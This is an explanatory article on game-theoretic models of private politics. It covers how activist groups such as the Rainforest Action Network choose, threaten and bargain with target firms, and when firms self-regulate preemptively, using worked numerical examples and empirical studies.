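# Game-theoretic models of bargaining between activists and firms

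## What private politics is and the game theory its models use

Private politics is the attempt to change a company's behavior by pressuring it directly, without going through law or government. In the summer of 2000, shortly before the Sydney Olympics, Greenpeace called for a boycott of Coca-Cola, one of the sponsors. Coca-Cola's dispensing machines used hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that Greenpeace blamed for adding to global warming. Greenpeace made a poster of the company's polar bears stranded on a melting ice cap and urged people to paste it on the machines. Coca-Cola announced that it would stop using the gases in refrigeration by the 2004 Athens Olympics. Baron (2003) points out in *Going Head to Head* that Greenpeace could have lobbied the Australian government or the US Congress for a ban, or asked environmental agencies for a new rule. Those routes, along with lawsuits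 and election campaigns, make up public politics.

David Baron, a political economist at Stanford, gave the practice its name and its first formal treatment. In *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (2001), he modelled an activist who wants a firm to change its production to benefit a group the activist supports, and who has influence only because the public might take the activist's side. Baron also separated three reasons a firm might spend money on a social cause, which can look identical from the outside: the spending is profitable, the managers are altruistic, or an activist has threatened them.

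Two years later Baron (2003), in *Private Politics*, set out a research agenda and defined both words of the term. "Private" means that the parties do not rely on lawmaking or the courts, and "politics" means action to further one's interests by imposing one's will on others. The article discussed four models: a contest of information between activist and firm for public support, consumers' decision whether to join a boycott, the bargaining that ends the boycott, and the choice of a lasting arrangement to govern the conflict afterwards. Egorov and Harstad (2013), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, credit the two articles with the term, while Baron, Neale and Rao (2016), in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, date the formal analysis from the 2003 article.

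### Why activists go to firms

Campaigners who target companies tend to say they do so because governments are slow and easily blocked. *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2005) quotes several of them. Michael Brune, then executive director of the Rainforest Action Network, which campaigns against logging and the banks that finance it, said that "companies were more responsive to public opinion than certain legislatures were." Carl Pope of the Sierra Club said "we're going now to the customers" after failing to get stricter fuel economy standards through the Senate. Paul Gilding, a former head of Greenpeace, said, "OK, you want to play markets – let's play." The working paper also credits Gilding with the complaint that lobbying takes forever and that corporations can easily lobby back, but Baron attributes those words to Thomas Friedman, the newspaper columnist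 who had quoted Gilding.

These are activists explaining their own strategy, so their account should be read with some caution, but it has some support from elsewhere. Abito, Besanko and Diermeier (2014), in *Private Politics and Public Interest*, cite the legal scholar Michael Vandenbergh's observation that the United States had passed no major environmental statute since 1990. They add that no single government can deal with some problems, such as labour conditions in a supply chain that crosses several countries. After the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,000 garment workers, more than 70 companies, mostly European retail brands, signed an accord on building safety.

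That accord was a legally binding contract, which shows that private and public politics overlap. Governments can also join a private campaign. When Greenpeace organised a boycott of Shell in 1995 over the company's plan to sink an old oil storage platform in the North Sea, the German economics minister announced that his ministry would take part. Activists boycotted Nestlé on and off for years over its marketing of infant formula, and Egorov and Harstad link those boycotts to the Indian government's effective ban on such promotions in 2003. Private politics is defined by where the activist applies pressure, so a campaign can still count as private if a government gets involved later.

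### The tools, with small numbers

In economics, a game is a situation in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. A model of a game lists the players, their possible moves, the order of those moves, what each player knows, and each player's payoff from every outcome. An equilibrium is a set of choices where no player would gain by being the only one to change.

Suppose a furniture retailer earns $100 million a year selling wood from very old forests. An activist demands that it switch suppliers, which would cost it $30 million. If the retailer agrees, the activist will praise it publicly, which is worth $5 million in extra sales. If it refuses, the activist will run advertisements and protests that cost it $40 million. The demand, together with the promised reward and threatened harm, is called a campaign, and the retailer is its target. This is a *take-it-or-leave-it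 offer* because the retailer can accept or refuse but cannot make a counteroffer. Agreeing would leave the retailer with $75 million and refusing would leave it with $60 million, so it makes the concession. The activist could have demanded more. A demand costing the retailer $45 million would leave it with $60 million whether it agreed or refused, and modellers usually assume that an indifferent player agrees.

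The activist decides how much to demand by *solving the game backwards*, starting from the last decision and working towards the first. In a version of the example without the reward, the activist can demand either a partial switch, which costs the retailer $20 million, or a complete one, which costs it $50 million. The activist values the partial switch at $4 million and the complete one at $10 million. The retailer moves last, and it would keep $60 million if it refused either demand. It would refuse the complete switch, because agreeing would leave it with only $50 million, but it would agree to the partial switch, which would leave it with $80 million. The activist therefore demands the partial switch, even though it would much prefer the complete one, because demanding the complete one would win it nothing.

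So far the harm has followed a refusal automatically, but the activist has to decide whether to inflict it. Suppose the protests cost the activist $3 million, and that once the retailer has refused it will never change its mind. The activist would then gain nothing from protesting and does better by dropping the protests. A retailer that works backwards will foresee this and refuse even the modest demand. A *credible threat* is one that the person making it would have reason to carry out if defied, so this threat isn't credible. It would be if two other retailers were watching and each would make the same $4 million concession after seeing the first one punished, since the activist would then spend $3 million to gain $8 million. Baron and Diermeier rely on this reasoning. Their activist follows through to protect its reputation, and they note that activist groups typically fight many more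 campaigns than any one firm faces.

Protests may also raise more money than they cost, because they attract news coverage, which attracts donors. Suppose protests bring in $5 million if the retailer has not switched, leaving the activist $2 million after costs, and nothing if it already has. Suppose also that the retailer decides whether to make the partial switch at the same moment as the activist decides whether to launch the protests. Each cell gives the retailer's profit first and the activist's payoff second, in millions of dollars.

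| | Activist launches | Activist holds off |
|---|---|---|
| **Retailer switches** | 80, 1 | 80, 4 |
| **Retailer waits** | 60, 2 | 100, 0 |

No cell is stable. If the retailer is sure to switch, the activist holds off to save its money, and if the activist is sure to hold off, the retailer waits. But if the retailer is sure to wait, the activist launches protests, and if protests are certain, the retailer switches. The only equilibrium is in *mixed strategies*, where each player chooses its moves with probabilities that leave the other indifferent. The activist launches protests with probability one half, because the retailer then expects $80 million whether it switches or waits. The retailer switches with probability two fifths, because the activist then expects $1.6 million from either choice. Three times in ten, the activist protests against a retailer that has changed nothing. Both sides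 would have preferred a switch without protests, even though neither made a mistake.

The probabilities can represent each side's uncertainty about the other rather than deliberate randomization. Counterintuitively, if the threatened harm doubles to $80 million, the retailer switches exactly as often as before, because its probability of switching depends on the activist's payoffs. The activist, however, now needs to launch only a quarter of the time to keep the retailer indifferent. Egorov and Harstad use the same circular reasoning for the period before a boycott begins. They model the boycott itself as a war of attrition, in which continuing hurts both sides and the first to quit loses.

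The remaining tool, signaling, applies when one player lacks information about another. The activist in these examples knows the retailer's costs, but a real activist often has to guess whether a firm is a soft target, likely to concede when pressed, or a hard target, unlikely to. Economists call such a hidden characteristic the player's type, and a *signal* is an action from which others can infer it. Suppose there are 100 firms, half hard and half soft. A hard firm concedes to a campaign 20 percent of the time and a soft one 80 percent, so an activist picking at random succeeds half the time. All 50 hard firms sue their regulators, as they would have done anyway, and 25 of the soft firms pay for a lawsuit to look hard. Two thirds of the 75 firms that sue are hard, so the activist expects to succeed against 40 percent of them. It expects to succeed against 80 percent of the 25 firms that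 don't sue.

The signal works only because it costs the soft firms something. If lawsuits were free, every soft firm would file one, and the activist would again face even odds that a given firm was soft. Baron and Diermeier suggest that a firm might send such a signal by fighting its own shareholders' resolutions, as well as by suing the Environmental Protection Agency.

### Bargaining or extortion

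Suppose a timber merchant offers the same retailer a supply contract. The retailer can decline and keep earning its $100 million, so it will sign only if it expects to earn at least that much under the contract. In ordinary bargaining, either side can refuse a deal and be no worse off than before.

A campaign removes the safeguard because the retailer can no longer end up with $100 million. It gets $75 million if it agrees to the activist's first demand and $60 million if it refuses. If the activist demands as much as it can, the retailer loses the full $40 million of threatened harm even if it gives in at once and nobody protests. Baron and Diermeier conclude that a campaign is "similar to extortion" and contrast it with contracting between parties who hold property rights.

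As a description of the firm's payoffs this seems to me hard to dispute.

As a moral verdict, it assumes that the firm was entitled to the $100 million. Part of that profit may exist only because other people bear some of the costs. Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people outside the transaction and the price does not reflect it.

Suppose that buying old-forest wood saves the retailer $30 million a year and does $50 million of damage to people living downstream of the logging. A campaign that ends the practice costs the retailer $30 million and spares the others $50 million, a net gain of $20 million before counting the cost of the campaign. Calling this extortion is unfair, since the firm was already imposing a loss on people who had never agreed to it. If the damage is only $10 million, the same campaign causes a net loss of $20 million, and the comparison to extortion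 looks much fairer.

The activist could in principle pay the retailer to stop, which would turn the dispute back into ordinary bargaining, but Egorov and Harstad rule out such payments in their model. Even where payments are possible, someone has to decide whether the people downstream should pay for clean water or the retailer should pay for polluting it. Baron counts competition over these entitlements as part of private politics.

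Abito and colleagues work out when a campaign leaves society better off, in a model where an activist attacks a firm's reputation and the firm responds by reducing some unregulated harm. The campaign can raise welfare only if reducing that harm is valuable enough. Even then it may not, because a damaged reputation makes it harder for the firm to hire and raise capital, and because activists may care about the cause far more than the public does. A campaign that only moves money from one group to another always lowers welfare in their model. Their example is a study of Indonesian factories supplying brands such as Nike and Adidas, where wages rose 30 percent relative to comparable domestic manufacturers with no detectable loss of jobs. Counting this as a loss depends on valuing a dollar equally whether a shareholder or a factory worker receives it, and they acknowledge that a measure giving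 more weight to poorer people's gains could reverse the result.

### What the models try to answer

The most practical question is which firm to target. An activist could reasonably choose the firm with the worst record or the one most likely to give in. American groups boycotted ExxonMobil because they thought its record on climate change was worse than its competitors', while Global Exchange, a group campaigning for fair trade coffee, picked Starbucks partly because the company's talk of social responsibility made it seem likely to give in. The activist must then decide what to demand, knowing that the firm will refuse too large a demand, and the firm must judge whether to believe the threat. Any account of who gains must include rival firms and the public as well as the activist and the target.

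The models also cover when a firm will move first. Self-regulation is a costly change of practice that no law requires, and preemption is self-regulation undertaken to avoid a campaign or a public rule. Preemption makes the influence of activists difficult to measure. Baron suspects that most boycotts fail, but compares counting them to judging the presidential veto by the few bills a president vetoes, because many firms set their policies with activists in mind, just as Congress writes bills with the veto in mind. In 2005 Baron and Diermeier could find no systematic empirical studies of activist campaigns. By 2016 Baron, Neale and Rao cited several, by economists and sociologists, though any such study must still account for how activists choose their targets and for firms that have already changed their practices to avoid being chosen.

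## One campaign as an offer and a threat: Baron and Diermeier's model

The furniture retailer in the earlier examples conceded whenever conceding was cheaper than refusing. Some companies refuse on principle, whatever the cost, and an activist seldom knows in advance which kind it faces. Baron and Diermeier built their model of a campaign around that uncertainty.

As with the retailer, the activist makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, consisting of a demand, a reward r and a harm h. With probability p the firm is *responsive*, meaning that it compares the two outcomes and takes the better one. With probability 1 − p it is *recalcitrant* and refuses any demand. A responsive firm concedes if

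profit after conceding + r ≥ current profit − h.

A soft target is a firm with a high p. The activist knows p but learns the firm's type only when the firm responds.

The reward could be public praise, a seal of approval or a promise to leave the firm alone. The harm could be a boycott, disrupted recruitment on campuses or personal criticism of executives. The Rainforest Action Network (RAN), whose campaigns supply many of the paper's examples, avoids the word "boycott" because it doubts that it can prove to a company that sales have fallen. Instead, it attacks the company's brand with "Days of Action", when up to 100 demonstrations take place in the United States and other countries.

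### The solved example

Baron and Diermeier assume simple costs and benefits to get definite answers. Each unit of improvement in the firm's practices is worth γ to the activist and costs the firm η. A reward of r costs the activist αr² and a harm of h costs it βh², so doubling the reward or the harm quadruples its cost. A high α means praise is hard to deliver convincingly, and a high β means the firm is hard to hurt.

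As before, the activist raises the demand until a responsive firm is indifferent between conceding and refusing. The best campaign is then:

- demand = current practice + γ[pα + (1 − p)β] / [2η²αβ(1 − p)]
- reward = γ / (2ηα)
- harm = pγ / [2ηβ(1 − p)]

The activist's expected gain is half of pγ times the improvement it demands. Setting γ, η, α and β all to 1 and current practice to 0 gives these figures:

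| Probability p that the firm is responsive | Demand | Reward | Harm | Activist's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

In the middle row, the activist asks for a change that costs the firm 1 and offers praise worth 0.5 for making it. The firm ends up 0.5 worse off whether it agrees or refuses. The activist spends 0.25 either way, on the reward if the firm agrees or on harm if it refuses. It has an even chance of getting an improvement worth 1, so its expected payoff is 0.25.

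The reward is the same in every row because the activist benefits from a bigger demand, and pays for the reward, only if the firm concedes, so the probability of concession cancels out. A threat helps the activist when the firm concedes but costs money only when the firm refuses. Threatening a firm that will refuse one time in five is therefore cheaper than threatening one that will refuse four times in five, so the activist threatens the first firm more and uses the extra pressure to demand more.

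This is why softer targets face harsher campaigns. A firm loses exactly the harm h whether or not it concedes. The firm with a p of 0.8 therefore loses 2, sixteen times as much as the firm with a p of 0.2, only because it is easier to persuade. This gives a soft firm good reason to appear harder to persuade than it is.

Cheaper campaigning has a similar effect. Baron and Diermeier suggest that the internet lowered β by making it easier to alert and organise supporters. Halving β in the middle row raises the demand from 1 to 1.5 and doubles the harm.

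### How large a threat the activist can carry out

As p approaches 1, the formulas give an unlimited demand backed by an unlimited threat. No real activist could follow them that far.

The activist may not want to carry out its threat, even with a reputation to protect. In the bottom row of the table, inflicting a harm of 2 costs the activist 4, while a new campaign against a similar firm is worth only 1. Carrying out the threat therefore makes sense only if the activist would otherwise lose future gains worth at least four campaigns through damage to its reputation. In the middle row, a loss worth one campaign is enough. In a later draft, Baron and Diermeier conclude that however patient the activist is, it will be tempted to skip the punishment once p is high enough. The softest firms should therefore face a milder threat than the formulas give.

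Some activists do follow through at great expense. RAN campaigned for eight years against Mitsubishi Electric and Mitsubishi Motors over the harvesting of tropical rainforests, although it was clear early on that the companies were unlikely to change much. Baron and Diermeier cite this as evidence of RAN's commitment.

Money is the other obstacle. Before starting a campaign, RAN expected it to last three to five years and cost $1 million a year. RAN planned on no more than three campaigns at a time, but three at that full cost would have exceeded its annual budget of $2 million to $2.5 million. In the model, a threat that costs more than the activist's budget is not credible. With a budget of 1, the activist in the bottom row could threaten a harm of at most 1. It would demand 1.5 instead of 2.5, and its expected gain would fall from 1 to 0.8.

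Baron and Diermeier then let the budget depend on donors, who give more when a campaign is more likely to succeed and would achieve more. A victory over one firm can therefore fund a harsher campaign against the next, and RAN did challenge each successive target in an industry to go further than the last. Donors also have a reason to hold back, because each benefits from what the others give. If n identical supporters each give only what is worthwhile to them individually, the budget is 1/n² of what would be best for them as a group, or one millionth with 1,000 supporters. Organisations like RAN could hardly exist if donors reasoned this way, so the formula is more useful for showing that free-riding shrinks budgets than for estimating by how much.

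### Why campaigns threaten more than they praise

Monroe Friedman, who wrote a history of consumer boycotts, observed that activists attack companies far more often than they endorse them. Baron and Diermeier offer four explanations.

The simplest explanation is that praise is expensive to provide and may not increase sales much. A seal of approval can require continual auditing, and customers may ignore it. RAN did not believe that its praise would help a company or that other firms would change their practices to earn it. In the worked example, if praise costs four times as much to deliver as harm, the activist facing even odds offers a reward of 0.125 and threatens a harm of 0.5. Groups that give rewards have also used threats. The fair trade movement certifies coffee, but Global Exchange still had to campaign against Starbucks before the company would sell it.

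Activists also prefer to confront soft targets. The ratio of harm to reward rises with p, from one quarter at p = 0.2 to four at p = 0.8. The campaigns that take place will therefore look more hostile than a campaign against an average firm would.

A third explanation is that harm makes an industry less profitable, which discourages investment and so reduces the activity the activist dislikes. Baron and Diermeier contrast this with rewards, which they say would raise a target's profit. This is the weakest of the four explanations. In their equations, the activist raises the demand until it has used up the reward, so a campaign of praise alone would leave profit unchanged. The activist's payoff also depends only on the target's practices, not on the size of the industry, so this activist cannot be choosing harm in order to shrink the industry. Michael Klein, a RAN board member, denied wanting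 to do so and said that companies could still thrive if the playing field was level. Baron and Diermeier answer that a level playing field with higher costs still means fewer firms. That may be true of a campaign's effect, but it doesn't explain why the activist chooses threats.

Finally, the fear of harm encourages preemption, which saves the activist the cost of a campaign.

### Choosing the target

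The formula for the activist's gain ranks possible targets. The best target is a firm whose conduct the activist cares a great deal about and that is likely to concede, can change cheaply, and is easy to reward or hurt.

RAN made such a choice in its climate change campaign when it decided to target an American carmaker and picked Ford, although General Motors had opposed climate measures more strongly. Ford's reputation was easier to damage because it sold cars under one prominent name, while General Motors spread its sales over Chevrolet, Buick, Cadillac and other brands. Ford's chairman, Bill Ford, had supported environmental causes and seemed likely to be sympathetic. Other groups' existing campaigns against the company added to the pressure. In the model's terms, β was lower and p was higher for Ford.

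RAN also targeted Ford because its vehicles had the worst average fuel economy of any American carmaker's. The company had also dropped a promise to improve the fuel economy of its sport utility vehicles by 25 percent. The model does not explain why this record should matter, because current practice cancels out of the activist's gain in the worked example. Ford's record also makes the case weaker evidence for the soft-target prediction, since an activist who simply targeted the worst offender on fuel economy would have chosen Ford too.

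The campaign to stop logging in very old forests is better evidence. The public didn't buy directly from timber companies such as Boise Cascade and hardly knew their names, so RAN first targeted the companies' customers, which were easier to hurt, though not the worst offenders. Kinko's, a chain of copy shops, quickly pledged to stop buying products made from old-growth timber. RAN then targeted Home Depot, the largest home improvement retailer, which agreed to phase the wood out. For the next retailer, Lowe's, RAN designed advertisements aimed at women, who its data suggested made most decisions about home remodeling. Lowe's agreed before any of the advertisements ran. Boise Cascade now faced losing part of its market, and it agreed to stop logging in old-growth forests. RAN used the same approach against another timber company, Weyerhaeuser, pressing the grocery chain Trader Joe's until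 it stopped buying Weyerhaeuser's paper products.

In its campaign against banks that financed environmentally damaging projects, RAN began with Citigroup, which had large consumer banking and credit card businesses. After Citigroup conceded, its chief executive, Charles Prince, offered to call the next two targets, Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, and urge them to make similar changes. RAN accepted. In the model, a firm that has conceded earns less than rivals that have not and would like them to bear the same cost, which accounts for Prince's offer.

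The columnist Alan Murray attributed RAN's success with the banks to three years of financial scandals, which had left the banks without the credibility to resist. The scandals plausibly explain why the campaign succeeded, but they cannot explain why RAN chose banks, because it had begun the campaign two years before they became public.

### When the firm fights back

A firm in the basic model either gives in or takes the full punishment, but real firms have other options. Weyerhaeuser used its employee newsletter to defend its forestry programs and keep up morale. Boise Cascade wrote to RAN's major donors and asked the tax authorities to withdraw the group's charitable status.

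To allow for this, Baron and Diermeier let the target choose how hard to resist. If it resists with intensity f, the campaign succeeds with probability

q = θh / (θh + f),

where θ (theta) measures public sympathy for the campaign. If the campaign fails, the firm escapes the remaining harm and carries on as before.

Threatening more harm doesn't always improve the activist's chances, because a firm with more to lose may resist more. Suppose θ is 1, each unit of resistance costs the firm 0.25, and the fight ends quickly enough that the harm done during it can be ignored. If the activist threatens a harm of 1, the firm's best response is a resistance of 1, and the campaign succeeds half the time. If the activist threatens a harm of 2 instead, the firm's best response is a resistance of 2, and the campaign still succeeds half the time.

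The exact cancellation depends on resistance having a constant unit cost. If each unit costs more than the last, the firm increases its resistance by less than the harm has grown. With a cost of f²/8, for example, doubling the harm from 1 to 2 raises the chance of success from 50 to about 59 percent. Greater public sympathy (θ) helps the activist even when the unit cost is constant. Doubling θ then raises the chance of success from 50 to about 71 percent, so an activist may do better to pick a more popular cause than to make a bigger threat.

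Resistance also explains why campaigns last. Suppose a firm is indifferent between conceding and suffering a certain harm of 2. If it can fight, conceding still costs it 2, but fighting costs 0.5 in resistance plus an even chance of losing 2, or 1.5 on average, so it fights. The activist anticipates this and asks for less. If the soft firm with a p of 0.8 can win half its fights, the activist's best demand falls from 2.5 to about 0.83.

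The activist can avoid a fight with a responsive firm if it can commit to keeping its terms modest even after winning. Responsive firms then concede at once, and only recalcitrant ones fight. Among the banks, Citigroup resisted for three years and JP Morgan Chase for one, while Bank of America conceded immediately.

The model treats public sympathy as fixed during a campaign, which may be its least realistic feature, because a firm's clumsy defence can win supporters for the activists. Before its 2005 annual meeting, for example, Weyerhaeuser banned questions from the floor to keep activists from speaking. The press ran headlines about stifled speech, activists disrupted the meeting anyway, and the chief executive had to admit his mistake.

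### Evidence on which firms activists choose

Lenox and Eesley (2009), in *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets*, carried out one of the first statistical tests, using environmental campaigns in the United States between 1988 and 2003. They derived their hypotheses from a simple campaign model of their own. Breitinger and Bonardi (2016), in *Private Politics Daily*, report that the sample had 552 campaigns against 273 firms and that smaller and less visible firms were less likely to become targets. This fits Baron and Diermeier's prediction if visible firms are easier to hurt.

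Lenox and Eesley also argue that activists should prefer firms with little cash, because rich ones can pay for lawyers and public relations staff. Large, visible firms often have plenty of cash, so the two arguments conflict, and size alone is a poor guide to whether a firm is a soft target. The answer may depend on the tactic, as the same company could be a hard target for lawsuits but a soft one for protests. *Sorting through Corporate Protest Tactics*, in the magazine strategy+business, summarises research which found that firms with ample resources attract protests but comparatively few lawsuits.

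Breitinger and Bonardi studied a milder form of pressure, criticism in the media and online, using data on 451 multinational companies from 2006 to 2009. Critics concentrated on large, visible companies, including makers of food, drink and clothing, which sell to ordinary consumers. They also singled out mining companies, which mostly don't sell to consumers. Brand vulnerability is therefore a poor explanation for the criticism of mining, though strong public disapproval might make these companies targets even without a consumer brand. Such criticism usually comes without a specific demand or threat, so it is only a loose test of the model.

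King and McDonnell (2015) provide the closest test of softness itself in *Good Firms, Good Targets*. Using data on corporate boycotts, they found that firms with a reputable, socially responsible image were more likely to become targets. Baron and Diermeier would expect this if such an image suggests a high p. King and McDonnell instead argue that misconduct by an admired firm is more noticeable and more damaging, and that a famous name brings the cause publicity. Greater damage still fits the model, as a lower β. The publicity explanation differs from the model's, because an activist who wants attention might choose an admired firm without expecting it to concede.

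Other researchers have asked which targets give in. Eesley and Lenox (2006), in *Firm responses to secondary stakeholder action*, assembled more than 600 actions by groups that, like activists, have no direct business relationship with the firm. They proposed that a group's power, its legitimacy and the urgency of its request depend on the combination of group, request and firm. *What drives firm response to stakeholders* (2014), a short research brief from the Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship, reports that firms respond more to groups with greater financial assets and to requests that the public considers legitimate. Both results fit the model, since a richer group can make a larger threat and a legitimate cause has a higher θ. The brief also reports that firms are more likely to agree when a group approaches several companies at once. This is plausible if each firm worries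 less about losing ground to rivals, but it fits poorly with the usual advice to target one firm at a time so that its customers can easily switch.

*NGO Activism* (Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith 2024, revised January 2026) provides the most recent evidence on how activists' choice of targets changes over time. It covers about 2,500 campaigns by international organisations against American firms. The observable characteristics of the targets did not change systematically as activists gained experience, so there was no sign that activists began with easy targets and moved on to harder ones. The model can accommodate this, because the softest firm remains the best target even when campaigning becomes cheaper. However, the result would look the same if activists had never paid much attention to softness.

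The timing of campaigns changed with experience. Newer organisations tended to campaign on the day of the firm's annual general meeting, when press coverage peaks but most shareholders have already voted. These campaigns brought in publicity and donations but had little immediate influence on the firm. More established organisations campaigned in the months before the meeting, and the firms' environmental and social scores later improved. So a campaign can be worthwhile for a young organisation even if the firm never concedes. Baron and Diermeier allow for a cynical reading in which the activist cares about money, but in their model the activist's payoff still depends on winning. If an activist can benefit from publicity without winning, a famous hard target may be better than an obscure soft one. Some later models also predict that radical activists will choose hard targets, for different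 reasons.

Baron and Diermeier warned that these tests have to allow for activists choosing their targets. Suppose half the firms in an industry have a p of 0.8 and half have a p of 0.2, and activists approach only the first group. Researchers will see 80 percent of campaigns succeed, although the average firm would concede only half the time. Collecting campaigns from newspapers can create the opposite bias, because a researcher could easily miss a firm like Lowe's, which gave in before RAN had run a single advertisement. King, in *A political mediation model of corporate response to social movement activism*, used newspaper reports of American boycotts from 1990 to 2005 and found that boycotts succeeded more often against firms whose reputation and sales had already suffered. This is consistent with the idea that weakened firms are soft, but it covers only firms that held out long enough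 for a boycott to make the papers.

Nobody observes p directly, so it is easy to reason in a circle. In *Banks Target of Choice as Activists Press Environment, Human Rights Causes* (2009), a press release from the campaign-tracking consultancy SIGWatch, its director inferred from the growing number of campaigns against banks that activists considered them a soft target. He may well have been right, but we cannot then use the number of campaigns as evidence that activists prefer soft targets.

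Researchers can partly avoid the selection problem by studying campaigns whose timing or intensity depends on something other than the firm's willingness to concede. Fioretti and colleagues used the Fashion Transparency Index, an annual ranking of clothing companies published around the anniversary of the Rana Plaza collapse. Companies set their own annual meeting dates, so the gap between publication and meeting is largely accidental. The effects of timing were similar to those in the full sample. Selmani Herab (2025), in *The Role of NGOs in Corporate Governance*, studied more than 30,000 campaigns against American firms and used the gradual adoption of laws that protect critics from intimidating lawsuits, which make campaigning safer and so lower β in the model. The study links campaigns to more forced departures of chief executives and more shareholder votes against management. Both designs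 give better estimates of how pressure affects a firm, but neither tests whether activists seek out the firms most likely to give in.

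## Conceding before the campaign starts: models of preemptive self-regulation

Lowe's gave in before RAN had run any advertisements, but RAN had already chosen it as a target. A firm that expects a campaign can change its practices even earlier, before anyone makes a demand. Baron and Diermeier add this step to the start of their model. The firm first decides how far to change on its own, and the activist then decides whether to campaign.

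### How much is enough

Suppose first that the activist can promise to leave the firm alone once it has done enough. In the worked example with even odds that the firm is responsive, the activist campaigns for an improvement of 1, and the campaign leaves the firm 0.5 worse off and is worth 0.25 to the activist. A voluntary improvement of 0.25 is worth as much to the activist as the campaign. The firm would improve by up to 0.5, the point at which it loses as much from the improvement as it would from the campaign. Any improvement between 0.25 and 0.5 leaves both sides better off than a campaign would, and because the firm moves first, it will offer little more than 0.25.

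| Probability p that the firm is responsive | Smallest change the activist accepts | Largest change the firm would make | Demand in a campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |

The firm avoids a campaign by conceding less than half of what the campaign would demand. This bargain is worse for the people or forests the activist wants to protect than for the activist. A campaign against the firm in the middle row wins an improvement of 1 half the time, or 0.5 on average, which is twice what the firm offers. The activist accepts half as much because it saves the cost of campaigning. If it spends the savings on a campaign against another target, as Baron and Diermeier suggest it can, the cause may still be better off overall.

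A campaign would harm a recalcitrant firm too, so the firm may make the same voluntary change, provided it objects to coercion and not to the change itself. The activist therefore can't infer from the change that the firm is soft.

Sometimes no change is acceptable to both the firm and the activist. With even odds, this happens once harm costs the activist more than three times as much to deliver as praise. The activist then threatens so little harm that the firm has little to fear, and the activist would rather campaign and win the improvement mostly with praise. Baron and Diermeier therefore expect firms to preempt campaigns that rely more on threats than on rewards.

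### The hold-up problem

Without the promise, the firm has no reason to concede early. Suppose it has improved by 0.25 and will not reverse the change. The activist can still threaten the firm just as effectively, so it launches the campaign anyway and demands a further 1, for a total of 1.25. The firm loses 0.5 on top of the 0.25 it has already spent, when it would have lost only 0.5 by waiting. A firm that foresees this waits, and the two sides end up in a campaign they could have avoided. Raising a demand after the other side has made a concession it cannot take back is called hold-up.

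Reputation can make an activist's promise not to campaign against cooperative firms credible, because an activist who exploits one such firm can expect no cooperation from the next. In the worked example, though, this requires firms to offer more than the minimum of 0.25. If every firm offers only 0.25, the activist gains no more from voluntary changes than from campaigns, so it loses nothing by damaging its reputation and gains an extra 0.25 by breaking its promise. If firms offer 0.5, each future firm is worth 0.25 more to an activist they trust, and the prospect of one more such firm is enough to make the activist keep its promise. An activist with more targets than it can handle is less tempted to break its promise, since campaigning against a firm that has already changed its practices uses money it could spend on one that hasn't.

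One group's promise does not bind another. Before RAN chose Ford, the Bluewater Network, Global Exchange and the Sierra Club had all targeted the company. Rival activists undo the benefit of preemption only when one campaigns because another has agreed not to. If the firm satisfies one activist for 0.25 and a second then runs the same campaign in its place, the firm loses 0.75 in total and would again have done better to wait. But if the second activist was going to campaign anyway, satisfying the first still saves the firm 0.25.

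An early concession may also change how activists see the firm. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* cites research which found that firms that restrict their own practices sometimes become more receptive to later challenges. In the model, if activists raised their estimate of p from 0.5 to 0.8, the next campaign would threaten four times as much harm.

### Deterring an activist who promises nothing

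The hold-up result depends heavily on the example's simple costs and benefits, which make a campaign worth 0.25 to the activist however much the firm has already done. In practice, rousing the public against a firm with a decent record is probably harder. Baron (2016), in *Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism*, assumes that a campaign's chance of success depends on the firm's practices as well as its vulnerability. Activists in his model cannot promise to stay away, but a firm can still deter them by improving its practices until a campaign is no longer worth running.

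Suppose losing a campaign would cost the furniture retailer $30 million, and a campaign against it would have an even chance of success. Each $1 million the retailer spends on better practices lowers that chance by ten percentage points, and the activist won't start a campaign with only a 20 percent chance of success. The retailer can therefore deter the activist for $3 million. If one firm in four will be a target, doing nothing costs the retailer $3.75 million on average, so it spends the $3 million.

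The retailer has a one-in-four chance of being chosen. If it could wait to find out, it would expect to spend only $750,000. But it has to change its practices before it knows, and by enough to deter an activist who has already picked it. Baron calls this the activists' leverage, and it means that a handful of activists can influence many more firms than they could campaign against.

A softer retailer, against which a campaign would succeed nine times in ten, would do nothing, because deterrence would cost it $7 million and doing nothing costs $6.75 million on average. Baron likewise finds that some soft firms risk a campaign, although they may still improve a little to lower the odds of losing one. Baron and Diermeier had concluded that responsive firms were more likely to preempt. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the only firm in the earlier model is certain to face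 a campaign. If the softer retailer were also certain to face one, it would pay the $7 million to avoid an expected loss of $27 million.

This makes the evidence on soft targets harder to interpret. If researchers find many soft firms among the targets, activists may prefer such firms, or the firms may have decided that deterring a campaign was too expensive.

### The race between potential targets

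When an activist can run only one campaign and will target whichever of two firms has done less, a firm can avoid being targeted by doing more than the other. If both firms have a p of 0.5, the activist loses nothing by following this rule, since a campaign against either firm is worth 0.25 in the worked example.

If neither firm improves, each has an even chance of losing 0.5 to a campaign, an average loss of 0.25. But either firm can avoid the campaign by improving slightly more than the other, so they keep outbidding each other until improving costs 0.5, as much as a campaign would. Both then lose 0.5 for certain, twice their average loss if neither had improved. Baron and Diermeier describe this as a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off.

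The two firms together improve by 1, while a campaign against one of them would have produced an improvement of 0.5 on average. Each firm changes less than the activist would have demanded in a campaign, but both change, and the activist spends nothing.

Baron and Diermeier compare the race to a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the runner-up's bid. The comparison is imperfect because a losing bidder there pays nothing, whereas both firms here have paid. It also matters that the activist spares both firms at the end. If it campaigned against one of them regardless, each firm would have spent 0.5 and still faced an even chance of losing another 0.5, and would have done better to do nothing.

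Each firm would then have to guess how far the other will go. In equilibrium, each picks an improvement at random, with every amount from 0 to 0.5 equally likely. The firms improve by 0.25 each on average, and the campaign against the laggard adds an expected 0.5. The total is again 1, so a race still achieves more than a single campaign.

### From one concession to an industry standard

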